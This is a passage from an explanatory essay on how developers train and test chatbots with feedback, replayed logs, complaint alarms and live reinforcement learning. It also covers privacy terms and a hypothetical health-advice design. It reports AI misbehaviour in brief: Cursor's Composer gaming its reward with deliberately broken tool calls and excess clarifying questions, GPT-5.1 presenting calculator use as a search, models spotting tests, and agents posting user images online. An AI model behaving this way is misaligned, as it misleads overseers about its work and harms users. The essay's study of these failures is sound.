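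Logs contain too few examples of rare dangers, so developers have to commission more. The two kinds of prompt then need separate scores. Suppose a test combines 900 prompts from a log with 100 dangerous prompts written by red-teamers, and a model fails on 2% of the logged prompts and 20% of the dangerous ones. Its failure rate on the whole test is 3.8%. If only one real request in a thousand is dangerous, the rate in use would be about 2.0%. Neither average shows that the model fails on a fifth of the dangerous requests, which may be the most important result.

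### Dividing the judging between people and AI

AI judges are cheap enough to label a whole dataset, and people can then correct the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) tests this approach. GPT-4o labels the pairs, a reward model learns from its labels, and the reward model's scores help identify pairs that GPT-4o probably got wrong. People label those pairs, and the improved reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO training.

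The choice of which pairs people relabel matters a great deal. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs with 80% accuracy, and people relabel 700 of them with 90% accuracy.

| Which 700 pairs people relabel | AI errors among them | Errors people fix | Correct labels people spoil | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 140 | 126 | 56 | 80.7% |
| Pairs the AI probably got wrong | 490 | 441 | 21 | 84.2% |

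In the real experiment, people labelled only 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The resulting models had higher win rates than models trained on AI labels alone, on human labels alone, or on AI labels with the same number of human corrections made to randomly chosen pairs. On HH-RLHF, all-human labels gave a win rate of 55.7% and all-AI labels 49.2%. On TL;DR the gap was only one percentage point, so human corrections could add less.

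The paper points to noise and bias in the full set of human labels to explain how a few labels from the same dataset could beat it. A reward model can partly remove both when it relabels everything, but it may also remove minority tastes, since it can't distinguish them from mistakes.

This kind of routing also works only if the AI's errors look suspicious. If GPT-4o consistently prefers flattery, a reward model trained on its labels will too, and the routing won't flag the error. So a developer should also have people check some pairs at random, and choose those people to suit the task. For example, crowdworkers would be a poor check on endorsement in emotional support, where strong AI judges agreed with trained raters more than crowdworkers did.

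### Setting limits in writing

Users shouldn't decide when a model refuses, because they tend to give low ratings to refusals that protect someone else. Developers can instead write down the limits and have an AI model apply them. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, did this with a list of principles. A model criticised and revised its own answers using the principles, then judged which of two answers followed them better. Those judgements replaced crowdworkers' labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled answers for helpfulness.

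In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the AI judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples. The judges also received notes on each request, including how objective and how controversial it was.

Of the three roles, AI feedback mainly replaces extension, the routine work of applying someone else's standard. People still have to write the principles, label the examples, check the AI judge's verdicts, and decide what to do when principles conflict. If they don't decide that, the judge will settle the conflicts in its own way thousands of times. An annotator who finds a rule absurd might complain to the project manager, but an AI judge may just apply it.

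Developers can still reward what users like, as Meta did with hearts, as long as this doesn't weaken the rewards that enforce the limits. It may have weakened them in the case of GPT-4o.

### Testing a new model on old requests

Developers can use logs to predict how a model is likely to behave in ordinary use before they release it. Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new models and used AI graders to count how often each model misbehaved. After release, they measured the same behaviour in real use to check their forecasts.

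OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the team registered its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across the releases it studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

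Most of the error, especially in the worst cases, came from imperfect simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation, whereas they can't prevent users' requests from changing. Tools are particularly hard to simulate because files and web pages change. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Giving that model access to the original session and a copy of the code made the simulation realistic enough that a model trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance.

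Replay can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. It would have exposed GPT-5.1's use of a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Models also seem less likely to detect a test when it uses replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all the examples from conventional tests.

Red-teamers are still needed to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

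OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, so these researchers have little choice but to use WildChat instead. The average error with WildChat is a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

### Using complaints as an alarm

After release, users can report things that nobody else could know. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The wording was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The fault became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained that all their data had gone.

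In Sheahan's method at OpenAI, AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether the assistant was to blame. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine and doesn't train the model to improve it. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

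If violations are twice as common in conversations with a worsening mood as in the rest, a worsening mood is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of safety. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 conversations show a worsening mood, and 4% of those and 2% of the rest contain a violation, there would be 40 violations in the first group and 180 in the second. Reviewing only the first group would miss 82% of the violations, so the developer would also have to review conversations at random.

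The alarm protects people outside the conversation even less. One user had ChatGPT polish a message asking someone for a gift card, which is common in romance scams. The alarm flagged the conversation only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

Human judgement enters this process when OpenAI writes the Model Spec and when experts label test cases for the judges. More capable judges came closer to the experts' severity ratings and found real problems more reliably, with GPT-5 doing better than the older o3 and o1. These test cases contained an unusually high share of problems, so the judges' false alarms may be a bigger burden in ordinary use.

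### Retraining on what users keep

Besides approval, coding tools can observe whether a programmer keeps or removes a suggested change. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns such reactions into rewards for Composer, its coding model. In a cycle of about five hours, the team collects billions of tokens from live use, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests, and deploys it. This speed keeps the feedback relevant, because users are reacting to nearly the same model that is trained on their reactions.

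In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and both measures are close to what the training rewards. An independent test of code quality would be stronger evidence.

An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests code as people type. Cursor reports that after similar training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase and both models had the same number of chances to make a suggestion, the new model would make 790 suggestions and users would accept about 303. Users would get about the same amount of useful code with 30% fewer unwanted suggestions.

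This makes user data safer to learn from than hearts or thumbs, but Composer still found ways to game the reward. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a task with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

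Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were useful, but a quirk of the reward kept encouraging them, and the rate of edits fell sharply. The team noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people who need working code will object. That is a good argument for faults that users can see, but a programmer may keep code with a security hole for years, and the model would still be rewarded for it. Health advice is even harder to judge, because the outcome may come weeks later and the user may never connect it with the answer. Testable outcomes therefore make user data safer only if the test covers the relevant harm and someone runs it before the model learns from the result.

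### What are developers allowed to use?

All these designs depend on access to conversations. Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports. The main terms for personal accounts appear in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's notice and the training-data page of Meta. As of late 2026, they are:

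| Company | When it may train on chats | How users can prevent this | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use temporary chats | Saved chats stay in the user's history unless deleted; temporary chats last up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Change the privacy setting, or use incognito chats | Up to 5 years, de-identified, in training data; 30 days to remove a deleted chat from storage |
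| Google | If "Keep activity" is on | Turn it off, or use temporary chats | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the setting is off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
| Meta | When people use its AI features | Unclear in Europe | No period stated |

Feedback can override an opt-out. If someone who has opted out clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. At Google, feedback can likewise make the last 24 hours of chats available. A developer's data from people who opted out may therefore consist entirely of conversations they rated, so it is a poor measure of how often those people are satisfied.

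OpenAI also makes an exception for Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work. It may train on those sessions even when the user has opted out, to strengthen safeguards against misuse. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. Anthropic's 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which introduced a request for consumers' permission to train on their chats, likewise excluded its commercial services. Consumer logs will therefore miss much of what professionals ask at work.

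Meta's terms are less clear. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on EU users' questions to its assistant. Hamburg's data protection authority advised in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* that people could object to the use of their public posts but not of their chatbot conversations. But in an undated copy of its objection form on a personal website, Meta promises to honour objections to both uses. Meta now also offers Incognito Chat and says it does not save these conversations and cannot read them. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that the mechanism for letting outsiders verify this has faced scrutiny.

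If a user withdraws consent by changing their setting, Anthropic stops using their chats in new training but doesn't remove those chats from training already under way or from finished models. Users also can't consent for the people they write about, such as a friend they quarrelled with. Removing both names may not hide their identities if the story itself is recognisable.

Publication is riskier than private training because nobody can recall a public dataset. WildChat could publish its conversations because people had agreed to that in advance. Private storage also carries risk. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). A developer can reduce such risks by keeping only what it needs. For example, it can count how often people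 ask about painkillers without keeping their medical histories.

### Designing a health-advice feature

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to answer health questions from the public. This design is hypothetical, but developers have tried most of its parts.

The developer starts with logged questions from people who allow training on them, and removes names, places and other identifying details. It keeps the patient's age and medicines where these affect the answer, because physicians disagree more when such information is missing. People with embarrassing or frightening symptoms may be the most likely to opt out, so clinicians write additional questions about those symptoms. They also write questions about rare but dangerous drug combinations.

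Several models then write answers, and clinicians write criteria for judging them, as they did for HealthBench. The clinicians also mark which criteria are essential. An AI judge applies the criteria, and clinicians check a random sample of its verdicts and the cases that are hard for it to judge.

Crowdworkers judge only whether the answers are clear. The developer asks them what they would do after reading an answer, not whether they like it. If the answer advises against ibuprofen and a third of readers think they can take it, the wording is not clear enough.

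The developer now has to combine the two scores. The earlier warfarin example had 16 positive points: 8 for warning about bleeding, 5 for suggesting a pharmacist and 3 for asking how long the pain had lasted. Suppose one answer gives only the warning and another does only the other two things. Both earn 8 points, or 50%. Suppose the second is also easier to follow, so it scores higher on clarity.

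| Answer | Clinicians' criteria | Clarity | Weighted score (70% criteria, 30% clarity) | Score if the warning is essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the warning | 50% | 60% | 53% | 53% |
| Does everything except warn | 50% | 90% | 62% | 0% |

A simple weighted average would train the model to give the more dangerous answer. Making the warning essential prevents this, because an answer then gets credit for clarity only if it meets every essential criterion. But too many essential criteria would produce long answers full of warnings, so clinicians should mark a criterion as essential only if omitting what it requires could cause serious harm.

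Before release, the developer replays a fresh set of logged questions and has clinicians check a sample of the answers. Red-teamers look for dangerous failures too rare to show up in the replay.

After release, complaints prompt a review. If several users say they couldn't tell whether to go to hospital, clinicians read the conversations, decide whether the answers were at fault, and revise the criteria if necessary. The model then learns from the revised criteria and never from the complaints themselves, because otherwise it could earn a better score by reassuring people who ought to be worried.

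The alarm won't go off when a user happily takes ibuprofen on the assistant's advice, so clinicians also review randomly chosen conversations. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

Complaints can still become a target by accident. If managers repeatedly choose the version of the model that gets the fewest complaints, they select for reassurance as a training algorithm would, but more slowly. When complaints fall, clinicians should therefore check whether the advice has improved before anyone counts the drop as a success.
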